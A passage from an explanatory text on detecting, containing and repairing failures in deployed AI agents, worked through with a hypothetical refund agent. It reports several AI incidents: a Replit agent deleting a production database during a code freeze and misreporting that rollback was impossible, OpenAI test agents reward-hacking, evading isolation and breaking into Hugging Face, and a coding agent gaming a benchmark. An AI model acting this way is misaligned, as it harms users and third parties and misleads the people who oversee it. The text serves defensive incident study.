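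Missing verdicts can do more harm than late ones, because they are rarely random. Suppose 7 of the day's 100 audited decisions are wrong, but the auditors set aside the 10 hardest claims, which include 4 of the wrong ones. The chart then receives 3 wrong decisions out of 90, an error rate of 3.3%, and the score falls on a day when it should have risen. To prevent this, the shop can count unfinished audits and set a deadline for them. It can also run a second chart that treats every overdue verdict as a wrong decision, and if both charts stay low, the missing verdicts don't matter.

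Complaints from customers can't fill the gap, because few people complain about a refund they weren't owed.

### Tests for changes in the inputs

Since verdicts take time, many operators also test whether the inputs have changed. The test compares this week's claims with those from a reference period. It needs no verdicts, so it can raise an alarm within hours, but it often does so for harmless changes.

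Suppose electronics grow from 10% to 11% of claims from one month to the next. With 30,000 claims a month, that change is far too large to be chance. But if the agent gets 8% of electronics claims wrong and 5% of the others, it raises the error rate by only 0.03 percentage points, or about one extra wrong decision every three days. A daily test on each of 40 features of the claims, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, would also give about two false alarms a day when nothing had changed.

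These tests can also miss concept shift, such as the change to a shorter deadline. It therefore makes sense to use input tests to decide where auditors should look, and to base alarms on measures of wrong decisions. If claims for one product suddenly use new words, staff can check 50 of those claims that day. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest turning such signals into a calibrated score and then applying a sequential test to it.

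The auditors need this direction because an overall chart responds slowly to trouble with one product. The shop could give each of 50 products its own chart. The total number of false alarms would stay about the same, because each chart would still produce one per 14,600 cases, but detecting a rise to 7% would take over a year for a product with two audits a day. Even a rise to 30% takes nearly 50 cases to detect. That is more than three months for the kettle, which has one audited claim every two days, but it would be about ten days if staff checked all five of its daily claims.

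### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. This is hard to avoid when real failures are rare. Suppose the monitor that examines sequences of actions wrongly flags 1% of ordinary claims. That is ten false alarms a day, or 1,000 for each time the agent tries to refund every open order. At ten minutes each, staff would spend 167 hours on false alarms for every real one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave 100 false alarms for every real one. For a fault like this, an exact rule about order numbers is far better than a monitor that flags whatever looks suspicious.

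In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) expect that balancing sensitivity against workload will get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow. People still need to report problems even when automated alarms are in place. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents before any monitor did.

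Microsoft's records show a similar pattern. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. Automatic alerts detected 115 of them (74%) before customers reported them. In 75 incidents (48%), staff did nothing except monitor the problem, because it was temporary or fixed itself. Each of these incidents took up someone's time, though they weren't exactly false alarms, since the company had rated them all as severe.

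The 74% is probably too optimistic for an agent that makes decisions. Most of these failures were easy for software to recognise. About 60% arose in the software that runs the models, most often as timeouts or a lack of computing capacity, and 74% of all incidents produced the same standard server error. An agent that wrongly approves a refund produces no error message. Ranganathan and colleagues also left out less severe incidents, so their figures don't show how many minor alerts the staff dealt with. Two of their findings probably apply elsewhere. Monitors missed problems on services with little traffic, much as the shop's audit misses the kettle, and misconfigured alerts caused some delays.

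### Tolerances for wrong output

Companies often set a limit on how long a service may be unavailable. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) points out that British financial regulators already require firms to set such limits for important services, and argues that AI systems need limits on wrong output too. In his example, a model that scores loan applications becomes less accurate as the firm takes on a new type of customer, but it still answers every request on time, so no measure of availability shows a problem.

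The firm should therefore decide in advance how many errors it would count as a failure of the service. Shelby recommends watching for changes in the inputs, running sentinel cases, and setting thresholds at which a fallback takes over. The shop's tolerances might be:

| Failure | Tolerance | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't respond | 4 hours | Automatic test claim every 5 minutes |
| Wrong decisions overall | 8% | CUSUM chart designed for a rise to 7% |
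| Wrong decisions on any one product | 20% | Extra audits of rarely returned products |
| Wrong answers on the 200 sentinel cases | 10 | Daily rerun |
| Refund for an order not in the claim | None | Check before every payment |

The chart's 7% threshold is below the 8% tolerance so that the shop has time to act before the agent exceeds the tolerance. Writing the tolerances down in advance also makes it harder for a manager to decide during a busy season that 9% is acceptable.

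Shelby's paper is a proposal and includes no field data, so it can't show that firms with such tolerances suffer less harm. He acknowledges that drift is much harder to monitor when a firm can access the model only through a supplier's interface.

### Checks that stay green during a failure

Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of operation of a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks on its set-up. Between April and June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system was failing but all its automatic indicators showed no problem. These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person found the problem by reading what the agent had sent.

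In one incident, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the notes a language model was to summarise. The model wrote a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system delivered it in a routine digest. A monitor that checked only whether the digest arrived on time would have missed the error.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that none of the checks in place at the time could have prevented them, though two had given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. For 13 of the 15 (87%), Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block at least half of similar failures. He concludes that such checks are good at preventing repeat failures but poor at predicting new ones.

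That conclusion is plausible, but the figures support it less strongly than they appear to. Wu included only failures that had got past every automatic indicator, which largely explains the 0%. The 87% is his own estimate of what the new checks would do, not a count of failures they had stopped. Even if the 15 incidents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Wu and an AI assistant both ran the system and classified the incidents, with no independent check. The study is good evidence that a heavily tested agent can fail for weeks unnoticed, but its percentages may not apply to other systems.

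*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes between a monitor that nobody has installed and one that can't be built with the information available. The shop can fix the first problem by adding a check, such as comparing order numbers, but the second requires new information. For example, if the order database records the wrong delivery date, no analysis of the agent's decisions will reveal the error, and someone has to ask the courier. Bajaj found that 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This share is hard to generalise because the incidents came from sources such as court records and regulators' files, and because some of Bajaj's categories of failure are silent by definition.

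Wu's most useful advice is to test monitors by causing the failures they are meant to detect. When he tested a new check this way, it didn't react, and he discovered that 67 existing checks had been running empty commands for months and reporting success. In another incident, the agent's message service was down for nine hours. One of its three alarms had a quiet-hours filter that silenced even the emergency channel, another recorded a warning without alerting anyone, and the third reported a successful restart without checking that the service was working. Wu now requires alarms to use a route that doesn't depend on the system they monitor.

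The shop can test its monitors in an afternoon. The engineers use a copy of the payment system to try to refund an order that isn't in the claim, and check that the payment fails. They then enter 12 wrong verdicts in a row in a copy of the CUSUM chart, which raises the score just past 4, and check that the alarm reaches the phone of whoever is on duty.

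## Stopping and containing an acute failure

Suppose that one of those alarms goes off at nine in the evening. Since the latest update, the agent has been reopening claims that it refused months ago and paying them, ten a minute, at $200 each. Every payment passes the checks on amount and order number. The engineer on duty knows only that money is leaving too fast. Her response has six steps:

1. Detect the failure, confirm that it is real, and write down the time.
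2. Stop the agent or limit what it can do, for example by blocking all payments or only those on old claims.
3. Bring the system to a safe state, in which queued payments stay put and new claims wait without getting lost.
4. Contain the effects already released, by recalling payments and warning the bank and anyone else affected.
5. Restore service in a form the shop trusts, such as last week's version or decisions by staff.
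6. Verify the repair before giving the agent back its full authority.

The list omits finding the cause because that can usually wait until the losses stop. Ranganathan and colleagues put diagnosis before mitigation in their account of how Microsoft handles incidents, but only about 28% of the severe incidents they studied needed an urgent change to the software. Staff eased many of the others by sending traffic elsewhere or adding capacity. But these incidents were mostly outages, which don't leave wrong payments to recover. The engineer should also save the agent's logs and memory before she restarts anything, since a restart may erase the evidence.

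### What a cap saves and what it costs

The loss from the loop depends on how long it runs:

loss = payments per minute × amount per payment × minutes until containment

If the engineer needs 30 minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and block the payments, the shop loses 10 × $200 × 30, or $60,000. A cap works without anyone noticing anything:

| Limit on the agent | Loop stops after | Loss |
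|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | $60,000 |
| 150 refunds an hour | 15 minutes | $30,000 |
| $10,000 an hour | 5 minutes | $10,000 |

These figures exclude genuine refunds paid in the same minutes, which would trigger the caps slightly sooner. They also depend on the agent staying stopped until a person restarts it. If it could restart itself each hour, the loop would pay out another $10,000 every hour until it reached the daily limit of $100,000. The software should total the refunds over the past 60 minutes, not by clock hour. Otherwise, a loop that began at 9:55 could pay out $10,000 before 10:00 and another $10,000 by 10:05.

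A cap delays some legitimate refunds. Suppose the agent pays 800 valid claims on an ordinary day, at an average of $60 each. That is $2,000 in an average hour and perhaps $6,000 in the busiest, so a cap of $10,000 an hour rarely matters. But after Christmas the shop might get 250 valid claims an hour for three hours, worth $15,000 an hour. The cap stops the agent, and the engineer checks a sample of the claims, then lets it continue at $10,000 an hour. By the end of the rush, 250 refunds are waiting, and the agent needs nearly two more hours to clear them. About 800 customers wait an average of 45 minutes, and the longest wait is 90 minutes.

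That is well worth accepting to avoid a $50,000 loss, provided someone is on duty to restart the agent. If nobody is, everyone waits until morning. The shop could raise the cap for rushes it can predict. A cap of $5,000 would halve the loss from the loop, but it would trip during the busiest hour of many ordinary days, and staff would soon learn to restart the agent without checking why it stopped.

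Caps also allow slower losses. A loop that paid one false claim every two minutes would add $6,000 an hour to the usual $2,000 and stay under the hourly cap. It would cost the shop $75,000 before the daily limit stopped it, unless a monitor detected it first.

### Reversible actions, staged release and rollback

The shop could hold each refund for two hours before the money leaves its account. If the engineer found the loop within that time, she could cancel every payment, and the shop would lose nothing. Every honest customer would also wait two hours longer, so the shop might hold only refunds above $100. Some actions take effect immediately and can't be undone, such as sending an email that discloses a customer's address. The agent should need approval to send such an email or have no access to addresses at all.

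A staged release limits how many customers a bad update can reach. The shop might give a new version 5% of claims, or 50 a day, while the old version handles the rest. If the new version gets half its claims wrong, the auditors will know within a day, provided they check all 50. If it fails badly on one claim in 1,000, a week at this level has only a 30% chance of revealing the fault.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the system. For the refund agent, the engineers must restore the weights, instructions, memory and tool settings together, because notes the faulty version wrote could mislead the older one. Restoring the agent doesn't recover money it has already paid out. If the engineers also restore the order database to its state at midnight, they lose every genuine order placed since then. They should rehearse and time both operations, because a four-hour rollback is too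 slow to contain a loop that costs $2,000 a minute.

### A simple controller that can take over

A fallback is a simpler, trusted way of operating that takes over when the learned system stops. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller runs the machine because it performs best. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor, which also has to be simple, tracks the machine's state and switches control to the simple controller when necessary. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

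The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a learned controller is driving a cart towards a wall at 2 metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the cart by 1 metre a second every second. The distance the cart needs to stop is

v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

where v is its speed and a its braking rate. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch when the cart is still 2.2 metres from the wall, even if the learned controller was about to brake anyway. A larger margin is safer, but it interrupts the better controller more often.

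The shop's simple controller might be a short program that pays claims under $30 when the order is less than 30 days old and the courier confirms the return, and sends everything else to staff. If 1,000 claims arrive each day, and the program settles 400 and staff can decide 300, the backlog grows by 300 a day, so the shop has a few days to repair the agent. Staff also need to keep deciding some claims while the agent is working, or they will be slow and out of practice when it stops.

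Engineers can calculate when a cart needs to brake, but they have no comparable formula for an agent that writes software or answers email. The fallback for such an agent may be to restrict it to reading and making suggestions.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power to a robot can be dangerous. A warehouse robot holding a 20-kilogram crate above a walkway with a suction gripper will drop it, and a robot on two legs may fall over. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore allows a machine to lose power at once, to stop under control and then lose power, or to stop under control and keep its power on. The warehouse robot should either lower the crate before shutting down or have a gripper and brakes that stay closed without power. Lowering the crate might take five seconds, and a simple controller should do it because the learned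 one may be what failed.

A stopping routine can also do harm when the software misclassifies the situation. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's November recall report, the software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull out of traffic. The car moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath before it stopped again.

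Pulling over often makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, only driving on would have been more dangerous. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after this kind of collision. After an accident, a machine should move only if it has good evidence that the way is clear, including the space beneath it. Otherwise it should stay where it is and call a person, even at some risk from traffic.

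Software can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the engineer halts the refund agent after it cancels an order but before it returns the money, the customer has neither the goods nor the refund. The stop should let the agent finish or undo the claim it is processing, unless that claim is part of the failure.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a business for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Only a written instruction to the agent protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote afterwards that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible".

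Lemkin learned of the loss from the agent. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's message that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty. Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, as reproduced in the press, don't give the hour of the deletion, so the time to detection is unknown. No alarm seems to have reached Lemkin first, so detection depended on when he next looked.

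Recovering the data took Lemkin longer than necessary because the agent gave him wrong information. In posts of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, he reported that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that the rollback then worked. Fortune (2025) describes him recovering the data manually. The Stack found that Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes. The posts also don't include the exact time it took to contain the failure. An operator should find out before an incident what can be restored, and shouldn't rely on the failed system for the answer.

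NDTV and Fortune report the changes that Masad announced:

- automatic separation of development databases from production ones
- environments for trying out changes before they go live
- improvements to the rollback system
- a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss the code but not alter it

The separation matters most because it leaves the agent unable to do this damage, even if it ignores an instruction again. The other measures make a mistake easier to catch or reverse.

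### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in to several conditions that occurred together. The agents were looking for answers online instead of solving the tasks, a form of reward hacking. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. They also found ways to exchange messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and wasn't running the monitors it used elsewhere in the company to read models' written reasoning.

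OpenAI's longer technical report shows that people had noticed parts of the problem several times:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and to the agents' message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
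| 5 July | An alert after an outage revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the known routes and resumed such tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the test, and on 20 July they linked it to Hugging Face |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI took 11 days from 8 July to detect the new activity and 12 to begin containing it, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July, three weeks after the agents regained access. It also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Material left over from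 the earlier activity had already helped agents running on a different model regain administrator access, so stopping the original agents would not have been enough.

Hugging Face was quicker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, which means two to five days after 11 July. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models refused because the records looked like attacks. The company used an openly available model on its own computers instead, and it advises others to have one ready.

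OpenAI's repair on 5 and 6 July is the clearest example of resuming without enough verification. Staff closed the routes they had found, but the same kind of agents resumed the same unsolvable tasks and found another route within a day. Staff could have tested the repair better by running a few agents on those tasks, with people watching, before restarting the rest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

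The June test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and is building tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

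OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim, even if true, doesn't show how well they would work on an unfamiliar one. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it decides to carry on. The 30-minute rule deals with that problem, but half an hour is a long time for some systems, and the refund loop would cost the shop $60,000 in that time if it had no cap.

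### Duties to report serious incidents

The main European duty is in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the Act's definition covers incidents and malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
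- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

After becoming aware of an incident, the provider has at most two days to report it if it disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases.

These duties have no practical effect yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so providers should expect to start reporting then. Settling refunds isn't on the list, so the shop would probably never have to report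 under this article.

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The definition covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify is debatable, since nobody was hurt and it began in a test. However, that test was meant to measure hacking, not deception.

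A report must also be complete to be fully useful. Cruise's first reports to the American road-safety regulator did not mention that its car had dragged the woman, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

All these laws start from an event, which makes chronic harm easy to miss. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model handles 50,000 applications a year, and the share it wrongly refuses rises from 2% to 3%. That is 500 more people a year, or about ten a week. Each receives an ordinary refusal and cannot tell that it was a mistake. If the extra refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group, they may well breach fundamental rights and count as a serious incident. But the bank or its supplier would have to compare hundreds of decisions to notice the pattern, and no deadline starts to run until someone does.

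Sidhu and colleagues note that providers may be unable to detect diffuse effects and then depend on reports from the people affected, who in this case don't know about them either. They also say there is no settled way to count harm that one model spreads across many people. The bank could treat the 500 refusals as one incident or as 500, and each refusal might look minor on its own. Near misses also go largely unrecorded. Older high-risk industries collect them systematically, but there is no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. If a cap stopped a refund loop after five minutes, the only record would be in the shop's own log.

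Regular reporting of error rates would fill part of the gap. Article 72 of the AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, so a provider that checks whether decisions were correct should notice a rise in errors from 2% to 3%. A regulator that received the error rates every quarter, along with the number of decisions used to calculate them, could also see the rise without waiting for anyone to declare an incident.

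## Correcting a chronic failure

A chronic failure usually leaves an operator time to choose a repair. Many operators would simply retrain the system on recent data, but that can be expensive, useless or harmful if they don't know what caused the failure. Guan and colleagues compare retraining without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

The refund agent's decline shows that the right repair can take little work. Of the 120 wrong decisions the auditors found in December, 35 came from the courier's new wording, and a few lines of code that turn "handed over" back into "delivered" would prevent them. The audit covers one claim in ten, so those 35 mistakes represent about 350 a month, which cost the shop $14,000.

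### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective, poor proxy | Replace the proxy, or stop using it for the decisions it distorts, then retrain | Collecting more of the same data |
| Wrong objective, correct reward | Add training cases in which the intended goal and the easier one call for different decisions | Adding cases in which they agree |
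| Erratic behaviour | Combine several runs, narrow the scope, or send doubtful cases to staff | Taking a vote on cases the system usually gets wrong |
| Label shift | Recalibrate | Paying for a full retraining |
| Covariate shift | Retrain with more of the newly common cases | Keeping the old mix of cases |
| Concept shift | Relabel old cases under the new rules, then retrain | Mixing decisions made under two sets of rules |
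| Ageing memory | Correct or delete the faulty notes | Clearing the whole memory |
| Forgetting | Include old cases in every update | Going back to the old version for good |
| Loss of plasticity | Retrain from a fresh copy of the original model | Updating the worn-out model more often |
| Changed tool or supplier | Translate the tool's output, or return to the earlier model | Retraining around a fault that the supplier is about to fix |
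| No affordable repair | Retire the system, or let it only advise | Keeping it because it was expensive to build |

For the late claims, the shop has to change the proxy. It could train the agent's decisions on the auditors' verdicts and use customers' ratings only to choose between two wordings of the same decision, so that the ratings wouldn't affect what the agent pays.

Correcting a system's behaviour without correcting the measure it exploited leaves the loophole open. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent achieved a sixfold gain by regenerating the test's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. The paper proposes requiring the program to store whatever customers supply and testing it with unpredictable values. If developers only rewrote the program, the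 next agent could find the same trick.

Recalibration adjusts a system's probabilities without retraining it. Under label shift, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (current odds of a valid claim / former odds of a valid claim)

When the share of valid claims falls from 80% to 40%, the overall odds that a claim is valid fall from 4 to 0.67. A claim without a photograph that used to have even odds of being valid now has odds of 0.67/4, or 0.167, which is a 14% chance. Guan and colleagues cite studies of clinical models in which simple recalibration often worked as well as more complex methods, and only major shifts required full retraining. Recalibration can't help when the same claim now calls for a different decision.

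Narrowing the scope works for erratic behaviour if the mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of case. Suppose claims for damaged goods make up 300 of the shop's 1,000 daily claims and account for 36 of its 50 daily mistakes. Giving all 300 to staff would cost $900 a day at $3 each. If staff get 4% wrong, they make 12 mistakes instead of 36. Avoiding those 24 mistakes saves $960, so the shop gains only $60 a day. But if 100 claims without a clear photograph account for 24 of the mistakes, giving staff only those costs $300 and avoids 20 mistakes, which saves $800 and leaves the shop $500 a day better off.

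The engineers also need to treat the agent's notes selectively, because some are useful. They can sort the notes by topic, rerun recent claims with one topic removed at a time, and delete or correct the notes that do harm. Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving every stored lesson an owner, a scope and conditions that prompt a review. In their example, a lesson doubles a program's waiting time because a web service is slow, and it should be removed once the service is fixed.

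Sometimes the best remedy is to switch the system off. Guan and colleagues report that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-warning model in April 2020, after a change in the hospital's patients caused spurious alerts. This decision is easier with a standard set in advance. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, which describes a general procedure for machine-learning projects, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) give the example of a factory inspection system that must fail less often than manual inspection, which has a failure rate of 3%. An operator could retire such a system if its failure rate stayed above 3% after repairs. Studer, Bui and colleagues warn that their procedure isn't designed for safety-critical systems, which may need further measures.

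### Why retraining can entrench a fault

If the shop restored January's version but kept training it on ratings, the old fault would return, as it did when the engineers replayed the updates.

Data that the system has shaped causes a different problem. Suppose the shop retrains the agent on its own past decisions, replacing the one in ten that auditors have checked with the auditors' verdicts. Assume that each new version copies every wrong answer in its training data and adds mistakes on another 1% of claims. In percentage points,

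next error rate = 0.9 × current error rate + 1

The error rate rises from 2% to 2.8% after one round, 5.3% after five and 7.2% after ten, and eventually settles at 10%. This is a pessimistic case, because a real system probably wouldn't copy every wrong answer. But the audit alone doesn't stop the rise. Training only on audited decisions would stop it, but each version would have only a tenth of the examples and might make more mistakes of its own.

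Some mistakes never appear in the data. Customers whose claims the agent refuses rarely send the goods back, so the shop doesn't learn which of them were right. If the shop trains the agent only on claims with a known outcome, the data will contain no evidence that a refusal was wrong. To get that evidence, staff could decide ten random claims a day without seeing the agent's answer.

Guan and colleagues cite a study of feedback loops based on hospital records. It found that repeated updates could raise the number of false alarms while a standard measure of how well the model ranked patients looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone, perhaps because the older records predated the model's influence. The shop can also retrain on its older claims if it first relabels them under the current policy.

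### How often to retrain

Suppose the shop starts selling phone accessories, which change so quickly that the agent's daily mistakes rise by one every two days. Retraining with fresh labels and full tests costs $9,000 and removes the extra mistakes. Retraining more often reduces the cost of those mistakes but increases the shop's spending on retraining.

Let C be the cost of retraining, a the daily growth in wrong decisions per day, and c the cost of each wrong decision. After t days the agent makes a × t extra mistakes a day, which add up to aT²/2 over an interval of T days. The average cost per day is therefore

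C/T + acT/2

As T grows, the retraining cost falls and the cost of mistakes rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

C/T = acT/2, so T = √(2C/(ac))

With C = $9,000, a = 0.5 and c = $40, T is √(18,000/20), or 30 days.

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Extra mistakes, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $1,286 | $70 | $1,356 |
| 15 days | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| 30 days | $300 | $300 | $600 |
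| 60 days | $150 | $600 | $750 |
| 90 days | $100 | $900 | $1,000 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by only 25%, so a rough estimate of a is good enough. Weekly retraining would cost more than twice the minimum. For the slower decline from 2% to 4% over a year, a is about 0.055 and the best interval is about 91 days.

The most important assumption is that retraining fully restores performance. If each retraining removes only 80% of the extra mistakes present at the time, the best interval falls to about 24 days and the daily cost rises to about $735. If the proxy is faulty, each retraining may add mistakes instead, and changing the interval will not solve the problem.

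The formula also assumes that mistakes grow at a steady rate, that each costs the same, and that a new version takes effect at once. If ten days pass between collecting the data and releasing the new version, that version starts ten days out of date, which adds $200 a day but doesn't change the best interval. C should include the expected loss from a bad update. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 adds $1,000 to the cost of each retraining and lengthens the best interval to about 32 days.

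### Scheduled and triggered retraining

An operator can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for a sign of trouble. Waiting sounds more efficient, but Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that a fixed schedule often did better. The study's 3,933 simulated runs gave each model a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each took effect. One trigger responded when the recent error rate passed a threshold. Another, called ADWIN, used a statistical test for a change in the error rate. These are the average accuracies on artificial data after the data began to change, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

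| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold policy used most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before anything had changed, while ADWIN often missed gradual change. The triggers' lead under recurring change could be due to chance.

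The threshold was a weak baseline, however. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the trigger fired when the average error rate over 200 predictions exceeded 27%. An average over 200 predictions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance alone would often push it above 27%. A CUSUM chart with a properly chosen threshold might have done better. On the other hand, the simulation supplied the right answer immediately after every prediction, which helps triggers and rarely happens in practice.

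Dasari also tested models that learned a little from every case. For these models, no retraining policy was enough of an improvement over never retraining to matter in practice. The result comes from a simple linear model that received correct answers immediately, so it gives the shop no reason to trust continual learning from ratings.

Other evidence favours triggers that take cost into account. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast how the current model and a retrained one would perform, and retrained only when the expected benefit justified the cost. Their method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. They also tested an earlier method, whose threshold version cost less than its scheduled version on six of the seven. Ordinary change detectors did badly when retraining was expensive because they don't take its cost into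 account. On electricity price data, one version of the ADWIN detector retrained once on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The best policy with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap and never when it was expensive.

A trigger may also save little retraining or labelling. *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) tested a trigger that watched for changes in the inputs that mattered most to models predicting computer failures. It retrained a disk-failure model 23.4 times on average, compared with 25 on a fixed schedule, and needed about 6% fewer labels. Both policies scored 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but a model that was never retrained scored 0.90. The operator could have saved far more by checking whether that model needed retraining.

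Late labels make the choice harder. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that when labels arrived late, a learned policy outperformed several simple rules, including a schedule with the same number of updates.

These studies disagree partly because they account for retraining differently. Dasari gave every policy a fixed number of retrainings, so a false alarm used up one that the model needed later. Regol and colleagues assigned a cost to each retraining, so a schedule that retrained unnecessarily cost more. The shop could schedule retraining with the interval formula and investigate early if its CUSUM chart raises an alarm. Dasari suggested a similar combination but didn't test it.

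### Checking an update before release

An update that repairs a chronic failure can cause an acute one. Suppose the engineers retrain the agent on thousands of late claims that it should refuse. Many of the customers who filed them also complained about slow delivery, and the new version learns to refuse anyone who makes that complaint. This does little harm until a courier strike, when the agent refuses 600 valid claims in one day at a cost of $24,000.

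The engineers first rerun the 200 sentinel cases. If 2% of claims mention slow delivery, about four of these cases will mention it, and four new mistakes could still leave the total within the shop's tolerance of ten. So the engineers should also read every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Next, staff run the new version alongside the old one without letting it act, which engineers call shadow deployment. Both versions decide the same 3,000 live claims, but only the old one can pay. Suppose the versions disagree on 90 claims. Staff judge those 90 without knowing which version made which decision, and find the new version right on 60 and the old one right on 30. The new version makes 30 fewer mistakes, which lowers the error rate by one percentage point. If staff instead audited a separate sample from each version, they would have to check about 5,300 decisions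 per version to detect a fall in the error rate from 4% to 3%.

Staff can also find the fault by reading the disagreements. If 25 of the 30 claims that the new version got wrong mention slow delivery, the engineers know what to repair. But staff won't see claims that both versions get wrong. The comparison also can't show how customers will react, or whether the new version will pay twice when a confirmation gets lost.

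For that, the shop has to release the new version to a small share of customers, and it should assign claims to the two versions at random so that a sale or a strike affects both. Krentsel and colleagues recommend the same sequence: replayed cases, shadow deployment, a small release and then a gradual one, with stop conditions set in advance. The shop might stop the release if the new version attempts even one refund for the wrong order.

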